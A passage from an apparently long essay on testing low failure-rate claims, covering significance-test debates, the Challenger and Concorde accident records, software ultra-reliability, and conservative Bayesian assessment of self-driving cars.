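The same can happen on a production line. Suppose one unit in a thousand averages ten failures per million uses and the rest average one. An inspector runs each unit a million times and rejects any with four or more failures. She will catch 99% of the bad units, but there are so many good ones that about 95% of the units she rejects will be good.

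Mayo replied that Howson had applied the test to the wrong kind of problem. Statisticians developed these tests for hypotheses that have no known frequency of being true. When such a frequency is known, as for the disease and the production line, statisticians can use it too. Dethier agrees with her, citing Fisher, Neyman, Pearson and modern textbooks. Pearson recalled that he and Neyman knew prior information mattered but concluded, "rightly or wrongly", that people could rarely put reliable numbers on it.

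This answers the charge that the tests rest on a fallacy. Neyman and Pearson designed them for cases like a new type of system, which has no population of similar systems to compare it with. The philosopher Peter Achinstein raised a subtler objection, that passing a test may still not be a good reason to believe a hypothesis. Dethier replies that the critics have assumed, without much argument, that a hypothesis's probability matters more than the test's error rates. He also doubts that Mayo's positive case would persuade anyone who did not already favour the classical approach. A buyer who has records of how often manufacturers' claims turn out to be false should use them, because a rejection at the 5% level does not by itself mean there is a 95% chance that the claim being tested is false.

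### The lottery paradox

If scientists may reject what is very improbable, it seems that they may also accept what is very probable. The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that this leads to a contradiction. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, the probability that any given ticket loses is 0.999. Someone who accepts every statement at least that probable will accept, for each ticket, that it loses. Together, these statements imply that no ticket wins, which she knows to be false.

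A failure rate of one in a million produces a similar result. Each use has a 0.999999 probability of succeeding, so a user whose threshold for acceptance is below that will accept that each of the next ten million uses will succeed. If she may also combine the claims she accepts, she must accept that the system will get through all ten million uses without a failure, although at least one failure is almost certain.

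Kyburg's own solution was to bar combining the statements, so that one may accept that each use will succeed without accepting that they all will. The paradox also affects rejection, because to reject a hypothesis is to accept that it is false, so it would help a follower of Popper little to reply that the falsifying rule only concerns rejection. Suppose a hundred manufacturers make the same claim, all of their systems have true failure rates of exactly one in a million, and a regulator tests each system a million times. If she rejects a claim at four or more failures, she has an 85% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one. She can reasonably act on each result, but she should not accept that every result is correct. Someone who hears only about the one system that did badly should be just as cautious.

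### Whether evidence always needs a rival

Ian Hacking, a philosopher of statistics, took the more radical position in 1965 that evidence only ever favours one hypothesis over another. This idea underlies the Law of Likelihood, which Sober later used.

Four failures in a million uses illustrate Hacking's point. Compared with a rate of one per million, a rate of five per million makes that result about 11 times more probable, while a rate of twenty makes it about 1,100 times less probable. The p-value is 1.9% in both comparisons, so a tester who looked only at it could not tell that the record supports the manufacturer against a critic who alleges twenty failures per million.

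Mayo replies in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018) that comparing likelihoods doesn't control how often people go wrong. After seeing almost any result, someone can find a rival hypothesis that fits it better. After k failures in n uses, the rate k/n always fits best. If the true rate is one in a million, a million uses will contain two or more failures about 26% of the time, and each time a critic could propose a higher rate that fits the record better than the true one.

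A defender of Hacking can demand a stronger preference than that. Suppose the critic must name a rival rate before the test and wait until it makes the result at least eight times more probable than the claimed rate does. If the claimed rate is true, the average value of this likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the ratio can reach 8 at most an eighth of the time; otherwise its average would exceed 1. This guarantee disappears if the critic may choose the rival after the test. In the million-use test he would then need four failures to reach a ratio of 8, as the 5% rule also requires, and if the claimed rate is true he would reach it 1.9% of the time. Both approaches protect the manufacturer because someone has calculated the chance of error.

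### Which claims are falsifiable

By 2022 no one had found a rule that all sides accepted, and Genin argued that philosophers had started with the wrong question. He quoted Redhead: "Popper demands in science refutability, not refutation". People can disagree about whether four failures or six should refute a claim and still agree that failures could refute it.

Under Genin's basic definition, which matches the one he and Kelly gave for refutability, testers must be able to keep the chance of wrong rejection as low as they like and still, with enough data, be almost certain to reject a false hypothesis. He then added a requirement that comes from replication, which is that if a hypothesis is false, a larger study should not be much less likely than a smaller one to show this.

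Standard tests often violate this requirement, including the 5% test of the manufacturer's claim. In 817,000 uses, three failures are enough to reject the claim. In 818,000 uses, the probability of three or more failures if the claim is true is just above 5%, so the threshold rises to four. If the true rate is five per million, those extra thousand uses reduce the chance of rejecting the claim from 77% to 58%. A second laboratory that repeated the test with slightly more uses could easily fail to confirm a correct rejection.

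Genin's solution is to limit how far this chance can fall as the sample grows, using the same small number that limits the chance of wrong rejection. Testers can meet the limit by ignoring extra results until they have enough to reach a sample size at which the test performs well. He proved that, under weak assumptions, the added requirement doesn't change which hypotheses are falsifiable. They are the closed sets, which include their own boundaries, so "at most one in a million" is still falsifiable but "less than one in a million" is not.

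No test of a manufacturer's claim that a product fails in "less than one in a million" uses can keep wrong rejections below 5% and also reliably reject the claim when the true rate is exactly one in a million. At that rate the claim is false, so with enough uses the test must have a high chance of rejecting it, say 90%. But for any fixed number of uses, the chance of rejection changes smoothly with the failure rate. If the rate is very slightly below one in a million, the chance of rejection must therefore still be close to 90%, although the claim is now true.

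The problem does not arise for "at most one in a million", because a true rate of exactly one in a million satisfies this claim. Any rate that makes the claim false is higher, and a tester can detect the difference with enough uses, though the number needed may be enormous. To have an 80% chance of rejecting the claim at the 5% level, a tester needs roughly 640 million uses if the true rate is 1.1 per million, and roughly 62 billion if it is 1.01 per million.

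A buyer whose contract specifies a failure rate of "less than one in a million" can still use the test for "at most one in a million", because a rate above one in a million violates both limits.

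## 1986 and 2000: Challenger and Concorde, two records changed by one loss

NASA could never have flown the Space Shuttle millions of times to test a claim about its reliability. The Shuttle had completed 24 flights without a loss when, on 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would lose its vehicle and crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

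### Where the two figures came from

The engineers had evidence from earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the kind the Shuttle used as boosters. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 of these flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Some were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. Careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. Each Shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk of a booster failure.

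NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the Shuttle carried one, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman replied that this made it hard to explain why the engineers' judgement differed so much from the managers' figure.

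The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines varied just as widely. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. The Marshall engineers' managers again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more failure. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so this meant at least one failure in 500 engine-missions.

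Feynman described no comparable calculation behind the managers' figure. He suggested that they either wanted to keep NASA's funding by assuring the government of the agency's success, or sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

### What a loss on the 25th flight showed

The chance of losing at least one Shuttle within 25 flights was 1 − 0.99999^25, or about 0.025%, if the managers' figure was right, and 22% if the engineers' was.

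The record contains slightly more information than that, because it includes when the loss happened. A first loss on flight 25 means 24 safe flights and then a loss, which has probability (1 − p)^24 × p. That is about 0.79% at the engineers' figure and 0.001% at the managers', a likelihood ratio of about 790. Someone who gave odds of 99 to 1 for the managers' figure over the engineers' before the accident should have given about 8 to 1 for the engineers' figure after it.

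The 24 safe flights were almost no evidence for the managers' odds. Even if the chance of failure were 1 in 100 per flight, there would be a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

Feynman interviewed engineers after the accident, and they may have raised their estimates because of it. If so, the rival rate was chosen after seeing the result. The 0.025% does not depend on any rival rate, however, and the later flights provide a fresh test of both figures, which were in print by the middle of 1986. NASA flew the Shuttle 110 more times before retiring it in 2011 and lost one more orbiter, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was 0.11% at the managers' figure and 67% at the engineers'. Exactly one loss favours the engineers' figure by a further factor of about 335, which raises the odds against the managers' figure from 8 to 1 to roughly 2,700 to 1.

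The whole shuttle programme had two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The 95% confidence interval, the range of rates a standard test at the 5% level would not reject, runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. NASA redesigned the booster joints after 1986, so the rate may have changed, but it would have had to be hundreds of times lower than the observed rate to match the managers' claim.

If the managers had claimed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the Challenger accident alone would have favoured the engineers' estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 8. Odds of 99 to 1 for the managers would have fallen to about 12 to 1, still in the managers' favour.

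### Damaged seals on earlier flights

All of these calculations count the first 24 flights as plain successes, but after several of them engineers found that hot gas had eroded or blown past the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA kept flying, and officials cited the safe return of those flights as evidence that the next one would be safe too.

Officials also claimed "a safety factor of three", because erosion on an earlier flight, 51-C, had reached a third of the ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman compared this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its design load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The designers of the O-rings had not intended them to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule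 out erosion three times as deep on the next one. NASA had fitted a mathematical model to the erosion measurements, but they differed from the fitted curve by as much as a factor of two in either direction.

Damage of this kind makes a claimed low loss rate harder to believe even before a loss occurs. Suppose one flight in ten had eroded seals. An overall loss rate of 1 in 100,000 would then require that at most 1 in 10,000 of those flights end in a loss. A handful of safe returns with eroded seals is too few to support that. Feynman compared relying on them to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

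Feynman also explained why warnings usually come before a loss. If the chance of losing a Shuttle is extremely small, many flights will pass without incident, and the exact figure will be hard to estimate from them. If the chance is not so small, faults and near failures should appear within a reasonable number of flights. NASA had seen plenty of these, and in the Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* he described the disaster as the end of a sequence with "warning after warning after warning".

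### Concorde's rate before and after 25 July 2000

The supersonic airliner Concorde had flown for 24 years without a fatal accident when an Air France Concorde crashed at Gonesse, near Paris, on 25 July 2000, killing 113 people. *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse*, the report by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), gives the number of Concorde flights until then as 83,941.

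Dividing Concorde's accidents by its flights gives a rate of zero on the morning of 25 July and 11.9 per million that evening. Boeing's figure at the time was 11.64 per million, by far the worst of any jet airliner then flying, according to a Washington Post article by Don Phillips that SeoulMan (2000) copied into a forum post, *Aircraft Safety Statistics*. A year later, Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001) put the rate at 12.05. Boeing counted one loss both times and had only revised its estimate of the number of flights. Across all scheduled passenger jets from 1991 to 2000, Boeing counted accidents that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft at a rate of 0.71 per million flights.

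Both of Concorde's accident rates are poor guides to its true risk. The 95% interval for one accident in 83,941 flights runs from about 0.3 to 66 per million, which is consistent with an aircraft safer than the average airliner or one almost a hundred times as dangerous. The earlier record of no accidents was no better as evidence, because an aircraft with a true rate of 12 per million would have a 37% chance of completing 83,941 flights without an accident.

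The second rate was also likely to be too high because people calculated it right after an accident. If an aircraft has a constant accident rate, a calculation made on the day of its first accident will exceed the true rate whenever that accident comes sooner than average, which happens about 63% of the time. The day before, the same calculation would have given zero, which is too low for any aircraft that can crash.

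One more accident hardly changes the rate of an aircraft type with a long record. Boeing listed 66 early-model 737s that had crashed or suffered damage beyond repair, and a 67th would have raised their rate by 1.5%. Boeing put an asterisk next to every type with fewer than a million flights, including Concorde and several types with a rate of zero. Such a mix is to be expected, because a short record can easily contain no accidents, and a single accident is enough to make the rate very high.

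The comparison also depends on the unit. Based on Boeing's totals since 1959, Concorde's rate of destroyed aircraft per flight was about seven times that of jets in general, but its rate per hour in the air was only about four times as high, because its flights were longer. Boeing preferred to count flights because accidents follow the number of flights more closely than the number of hours.

Suppose someone had claimed before the crash that Concorde had at most one fatal accident per million flights, roughly the standard of other airliners. If its rate was exactly one per million, the chance of at least one accident in 83,941 flights was about 8%, so a test at the 5% level would not reject the claim. More flights could not have settled the question soon, because at the pace of its last five years Concorde would have needed almost 300 more years to reach a million.

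### Why regulators grounded Concorde anyway

Britain withdrew Concorde's certificate of airworthiness three weeks after the crash because of how the aircraft was lost, not because of its accident rate. The Christian Science Monitor's *'World's favorite airline' flys a little slower* quoted Sir Malcolm Field, chairman of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, as saying that "a tire burst alone should never cause the loss of a public transport aircraft". According to the joint recommendation that the BEA and its British counterpart issued on the day of the withdrawal, a tyre had disintegrated during take-off, probably after running over a piece of metal, and the aircraft had crashed less than a minute and a half later.

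One crash was enough to refute the universal claim that a tyre burst could not bring down a Concorde. The refutation mattered a great deal because Concorde's tyres failed so often. The BEA found 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, or about one in 1,500 flights. The rate for the long-haul Airbus A340 was roughly one in 100,000, although airlines may not have reported every case. Twelve of the 57 Concorde cases had damaged the wings or fuel tanks, and six of these had punctured a tank, but none had ruptured a tank or caused a fire.

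Concorde's 57 tyre failures without a crash were weak evidence of safety for the same reason as the Shuttle's 24 flights. If each tyre failure had a one in sixty chance of destroying the aircraft, there would still be about a 38% chance of no crash in 57 failures.

Concorde's engineers had taken their warnings more seriously than NASA's managers took theirs. In June 1979 two tyres failed as a Concorde took off from Washington, and debris punctured three fuel tanks. The manufacturer, Aérospatiale, studied the event and concluded that the risk was greater than assumed when the aircraft was certified. Concorde received stronger wheels and tyres and a system to detect low tyre pressure. Tyre failures on take-off fell from 13 in about 24,000 flights before 1982 to one in about 17,000 after 1994, though the BEA cautioned that such small numbers show only a general trend. Aérospatiale also judged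 the fire risk to be limited, partly because the punctures were small, and concluded that the underside of the wings needed no extra protection.

In 2000 the tank failed in a different way. A panel about 32 centimetres square had burst outwards, and the BEA considered whether a blow from a piece of tyre had pushed the fuel inside against the tank wall. Investigators fired pieces of tyre at test tanks but could not reproduce the rupture. Popper would have wanted a reproducible effect before giving up a physical theory, but the panel lay on the runway, where a sceptic like the one in his example of the white ravens could have examined it.

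Charles Coste of the French civil aviation directorate told the Christian Science Monitor that Concorde's limited flying hours made it necessary to be especially vigilant after an accident. A regulator can reasonably ground an aircraft when the upper end of the interval for its accident rate is 66 per million flights, even if the lower end is 0.3.

### How much one event can count against a claim

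Concorde's certification had assumed fewer than one double tyre burst in ten million flying hours. After a single event in 1979 in which two tyres failed, Aérospatiale changed the estimate to between one in 100,000 hours and one in ten million. The BEA says nobody had reported another since, although its own list of punctured tanks includes a 1981 take-off from New York on which two tyres burst.

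The BEA doesn't say how many hours Concorde had flown by June 1979, but its totals imply fewer than about 67,000. At the certified rate, the chance of any double burst by then was under 0.7%. In 1979 the first tyre's failure led to the second, so a low chance of one tyre bursting on its own gave little assurance that two wouldn't burst.

The table compares this event with the two accidents. The rival rates are the engineers' figure for the Shuttle, the top of Aérospatiale's revised range for the tyres, and the best-fitting rate for the Concorde crash.

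| | Double tyre burst, 1979 | Challenger, 1986 | Concorde crash, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed rate | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 100,000 flights | 1 in a million flights |
| Exposure | under 67,000 hours | 25 flights | 83,941 flights |
| Events expected at the claimed rate | under 0.007 | 0.00025 | 0.084 |
| Rival rate | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 flights | 12 in a million flights |
| Likelihood ratio against the claim | 50 to 100 | about 790 | 4.8 |
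| Odds for the claim, starting from 99 to 1 | between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1 | 1 to 8 | 21 to 1 |

The third row largely determines the others. If a claim implies an average of m events, the Poisson probability of exactly one event is m × e^(−m). Under any rival claim, that probability is at most e^(−1), or 37%, which occurs when the rival predicts an average of one event. The likelihood ratio against the original claim is therefore at most e^(m−1)/m, which is close to 0.37/m when m is small. For Challenger the limit is about 1,500, and the engineers' figure gives a ratio half that large. For the Concorde crash the limit is 4.8.

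Even the factor of 4.8 overstates the evidence against "one per million", because the rate of 12 per million comes from the crash itself and nobody had proposed it beforehand. Suppose a critic had instead predicted 100 fatal accidents per million Concorde flights. If that rate were right, we would expect about eight accidents in 83,941 flights, and a record with only one favours "one per million" over it by about 41 to 1.

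## From 1993: How much operation it takes to support a very low failure rate

Twenty-four safe flights were far too few to support the Shuttle managers' figure of one loss in 100,000. The binomial formula gives the number of safe flights that would be enough, and how many more would be needed if one flight failed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n uses without a failure. If its failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is ln 20, or about 2.996. At any rate above about 3/n, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. This makes 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest rate we can't reject at that level. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this rule of three to medical readers in 1983. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can reject a death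 rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

The rule explains why the manufacturer's claim of at most one failure per million uses needs three million uses without a failure to support it. If one failure occurs, the tester looks for the rate at which a record with at most one failure would have a 5% chance. Writing m for np, she solves

e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05,

which gives m = 4.74. She can therefore still support the claim, but she needs 4.74 million uses. The table continues the calculation and adds the chance that two systems that meet the claim would pass each test.

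| Failures permitted | Uses needed | Chance of passing at half the allowed rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of the allowed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75 million | 46% | 99% |

Permitting one failure adds 1.75 million uses to the required test, permitting a second adds another 1.55 million, and a third adds 1.46 million. The hundredth adds less than 1.1 million. A manufacturer whose system is good but not perfect does better with a longer test that permits a few failures, because the system will often fail a test that permits none.

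The tester has to choose a row before she starts. Suppose she plans for three million uses without a failure, but sees one failure and extends the test to 4.74 million uses, hoping to see no more. A system that fails just over once in a million uses then has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

These figures also assume that nobody changes the system. If engineers repair the fault behind the failure, the earlier uses are evidence about a system that no longer exists, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. A cautious tester would start again from zero and require another three million uses. If the failure came at use 2.5 million, leaving the fault in place would require only 2.24 million more, so a repair can make safety harder to demonstrate even when it makes the system safer.

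### A billion hours without a failure

Guidance for civil airliners set a much lower limit, fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation, although it excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this limit is not absurd. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years, so at that rate the fleet has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Since each aircraft has many critical systems, limiting the risk from any one of them to 10% is hardly too strict.

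A billion hours is about 114,000 years. The rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take one copy of the system 342,000 years. With one failure, the requirement rises to about 540,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter target, a 10^-9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testers running ten copies side by side would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies the average wait would be 114 years.

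That first failure would be weak evidence about the system's failure rate. Butler and Finelli considered a test that ends at the first failure and rejects the system if its copies have run for a total of less than 513 million hours. This limits the chance of rejecting a system that just meets the target to 5%, but a system that fails ten times as often as allowed would still pass about 60% of the time. Waiting for a third failure would cut that to about 1%, but the test would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies.

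Both 1993 papers examined ways to reduce the testing needed, such as extrapolating from how much a program improves as its bugs are repaired. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Testers then wait longer to find each remaining fault, and removing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

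Another way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million inputs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes, especially on difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would allow. A test that shows no joint failures may have been too short. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours if they were independent. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years will probably still show no joint failures.

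Certifiers responded by relying on good practice instead of measured failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this meant requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that cannot establish it. They preferred designs in which software does not have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance, for example, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support that rate.

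Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their main conclusion still valid. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but had also shifted the doubt to whether the testing equipment detects failures. They also noted that many people had wrongly cited them for a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 on what anyone can demonstrate, when they had said only that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Targets had also become more demanding, since the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of 10^-7 per demand and a proposed successor design needed 10^-9.

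### What a clean record implies about the future

An upper bound is based on how a bad system would probably have performed in the test. A passenger is more likely to want to know the chance that the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that chance with Bayes' rule, starting from a form of complete ignorance about the failure rate.

Their result follows if every failure rate λ is equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀ × e^(−λt₀). A system with rate λ survives a further t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over all values of λ gives

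chance of surviving t more hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. An assessor with no other knowledge must watch the system run for a billion hours without a failure before saying that it will more likely than not run for another billion.

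After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t₀ hours without one is only one half. If the system instead failed once in the first t₀ hours, and nobody has changed it, the probability is the square of that, one quarter.

Strong prior evidence of good design can justify more confidence than testing alone. But Littlewood and Strigini found that testing adds little to that confidence when the target is far longer than the test. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours without a failure, but can test for only a thousand hours, essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

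Her starting beliefs therefore matter a great deal, even when she tries to assume nothing. If she treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, she gives the claim "at most one in a million" only a one-in-a-million chance of being true before she sees any evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, which dates from 2011, lets an assessor state only the beliefs she can defend. Many complete sets of prior beliefs will be consistent with these, and she calculates the result using the one least favourable to the system. Her final confidence therefore cannot come from an optimistic assumption made for convenience.

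Earlier versions of the method applied only to records without failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended it to records with some, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed the work further. Their assessor wants to know whether a self-driving car's rate of fatal accidents per mile, X, is at most some required bound p. She states three numbers:

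- ε, a target well below p that the developers were trying to reach
- θ, her confidence before road testing that X is at most ε
- p_l, a rate below which no car could go, because tyres and engines sometimes fail

Suppose the cars have k fatal accidents in n miles. For any complete prior distribution F, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(X ≤ p) = ∫₀ᵖ x^k (1 − x)^(n−k) dF(x) / ∫₀¹ x^k (1 − x)^(n−k) dF(x).

The theorem identifies the lowest value that this expression can take. If p is greater than ε, the least favourable prior puts all its weight on two rates. It gives weight θ to a rate x₁ between p_l and ε, and weight 1 − θ to a rate x₃ that violates the bound or lies at its very edge. The assessor's guaranteed confidence is then

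θ x₁^k (1 − x₁)^(n−k) / [θ x₁^k (1 − x₁)^(n−k) + (1 − θ) x₃^k (1 − x₃)^(n−k)].

To prove this, Zhao and colleagues first show that three rates can stand in for any prior: one that meets the target, one between the target and the bound, and one above the bound. They then show that some prior without the middle rate gives lower confidence. That leaves the rate that meets the target and the rate above the bound. Confidence is lowest when the first makes the record as improbable as possible and the second makes it as probable as possible.

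If there have been no accidents, the worst good rate is ε, since it is the likeliest of the good rates to have caused an accident by now. The worst bad rate is p itself, since it is the likeliest of the bad ones to have avoided one. The formula then simplifies to

odds that the bound holds = θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)), approximately.

In the main example, p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for American drivers in 2013, and ε is a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet the target ε has odds of 9 to 1, and she needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident in the bound p. That takes 69 million miles without a death. The rule of three requires 275 million, a figure the RAND Corporation had already published. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

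The guaranteed confidence in any bound stricter than ε remains zero however many accident-free miles the cars drive, because the assessor has said nothing about how far below ε the rate might be.

The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Someone who wants the expected accident rate needs a different prior from someone who wants confidence in a bound. Zhao and colleagues show that using either prior for the other question gives overly optimistic results, even though each is the most pessimistic choice for its own question.

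### How one failure changes the calculation

A single death changes the worst good rate from ε to p_l, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10^-15 per mile. A death would be extremely unlikely with a car that safe, so the lower the good rate is assumed to be, the more strongly the death suggests that the car is one of the bad ones.

This greatly increases the mileage needed after a death. In the main example, the assessor who needed 69 million miles without a death needs about 1.56 billion if there is one. Under the rule for upper bounds, one death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million. An assessor with strong confidence beforehand therefore needs fewer miles if there are no deaths, but far more if there is one.

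For a stricter bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that reaching 95% confidence takes 3.88 billion miles with one death. With a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, it takes 1.15 billion miles, the same number the rule for upper bounds gives. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, it takes 948 million.

Much of the difference comes from p_l, which has no effect when there are no deaths. If the assessor raised p_l from 10^-15 to 10^-12, still less than a hundredth of the developers' target, the 3.88 billion miles would fall to about 2.2 billion. She therefore needs a good reason for her choice of p_l, which she might have regarded as a technicality.

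When there have been many deaths, the method is hard to defend as a description of anyone's beliefs. In another example, the bound is 8.72 deaths per billion miles and there have been 43 deaths. The method requires 79 billion miles, about twelve times as many as the prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. Over that distance, 43 deaths is a sixteenth of the rate set by the bound. We would expect 688 deaths at one of the two rates in the least favourable prior, and fewer than 0.0001 at the other. Nobody who saw 43 deaths would still think those two rates were the only possibilities.

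Zhao and colleagues argue that the large number serves public safety because the method avoids hidden optimism. Their better defence seems to be that an assessor who can justify further beliefs may add them and get a less pessimistic answer. After 43 deaths, an assessor who refuses to consider any rate between the two extremes is ignoring evidence, and the extra miles do not make her caution more reasonable.

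After a death, a company might ask how many more miles it must drive before its record again supports the claim it supported earlier. In the main example, where the earlier record is 69 million miles, it must drive about 1.49 billion more. As the earlier record gets long enough to support a claim very close to the target, the extra distance levels off at 1/ε, or about 9.2 billion miles.

### When the tests may be correlated

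All these calculations assume that the outcome of one use has no effect on the next. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt this by adding a second unknown, λ, the probability that a failure is followed immediately by another. If λ equals the overall failure rate, the uses are independent. If it is higher, failures cluster, and if it is lower, failures and successes tend to alternate. The assessor states how confident she is in each possibility, and again takes the least favourable prior consistent with what she has stated.

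If an assessor suspects that failures may be clustered, a longer record without failures can reduce her confidence. In one example, she is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. She also sees a 5% chance that failures are clustered. Her guaranteed confidence in the 1-in-10,000 claim peaks at about 90% after 36,000 tests without a failure, then falls to 85% after 100,000 and to 9% after 500,000.

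The explanation is an extreme form of clustering in which every test has the same outcome as the first. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. If the tests are independent, a system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests and less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000. An unbroken run of successes therefore eventually fits the higher failure rate with clustered outcomes better than the lower rate with independent ones. This is plausible because a very long clean record might also mean that the tests were too easy or that the equipment was missing failures.

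The outcome is better if the system might have no faults, as a very simple reactor protection system might. A faultless system passes every test, so the assessor's confidence never falls. Her confidence still has a ceiling, because she cannot distinguish a faultless system from a faulty one whose test results are perfectly correlated. If she is 70% confident that there are no faults and gives a 5% chance to clustering, her guaranteed confidence cannot exceed about 93%.

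A failure can remove this obstacle, because a record with one failure and one success contradicts the claim that every test has the same outcome. Salako and Zhao found that after a few failures, a long enough run of later successes can bring the assessor's confidence in the bound as close to certainty as she likes, which was impossible in the first example without any failures. This takes many more tests, and each further failure greatly increases the number. If the failures are isolated and her initial confidence in clustering is at least as high as her confidence in the target, her guaranteed confidence stays at zero however many tests she runs.

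### Whether the starting confidence can be justified

The main objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that much of the final confidence comes from θ, the assessor's confidence before testing. In the example with 69 million miles, road testing raised confidence that the cars met the target only from 90% to 95%. An assessor who began with 95% confidence would have needed no road testing.

Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for this confidence. Developers can run simulations, or build a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and check that system by conventional methods. They can also ask what fraction of similar systems, checked in the same way, proved free of safety faults after extensive use.

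The last of these runs into a difficulty that Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give the 90% in the example. But a car would count as a success only if it were known to meet the target of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, and by the rule of three, showing this for one car takes about 27 billion miles without a death. The assessor would also have to argue that the new car is similar enough to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted measure of similarity for software.

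Zhao and colleagues concede that justifying such strong beliefs "requires investigation", but they reply that their method removes a separate problem. Any Bayesian assessor needs some prior confidence, and a conventional one must also specify a complete distribution, most of which she cannot support with evidence. Under their method she must defend only a few numbers, and a critic can see which of them the argument depends on.

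This is a reasonable defence of the inference, but it doesn't supply the evidence for θ. The method is most useful for modest claims, because earlier systems can have records long enough to justify the starting confidence. In another of their examples, the bound is one failure per thousand miles and the target is one per 10,000 miles. An assessor who is 90% confident in the target needs fewer than a thousand miles without a failure to support the bound, and a developer could check the target itself in about 30,000 miles.

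## 1996: Ariane 5 and failure rates carried into new conditions

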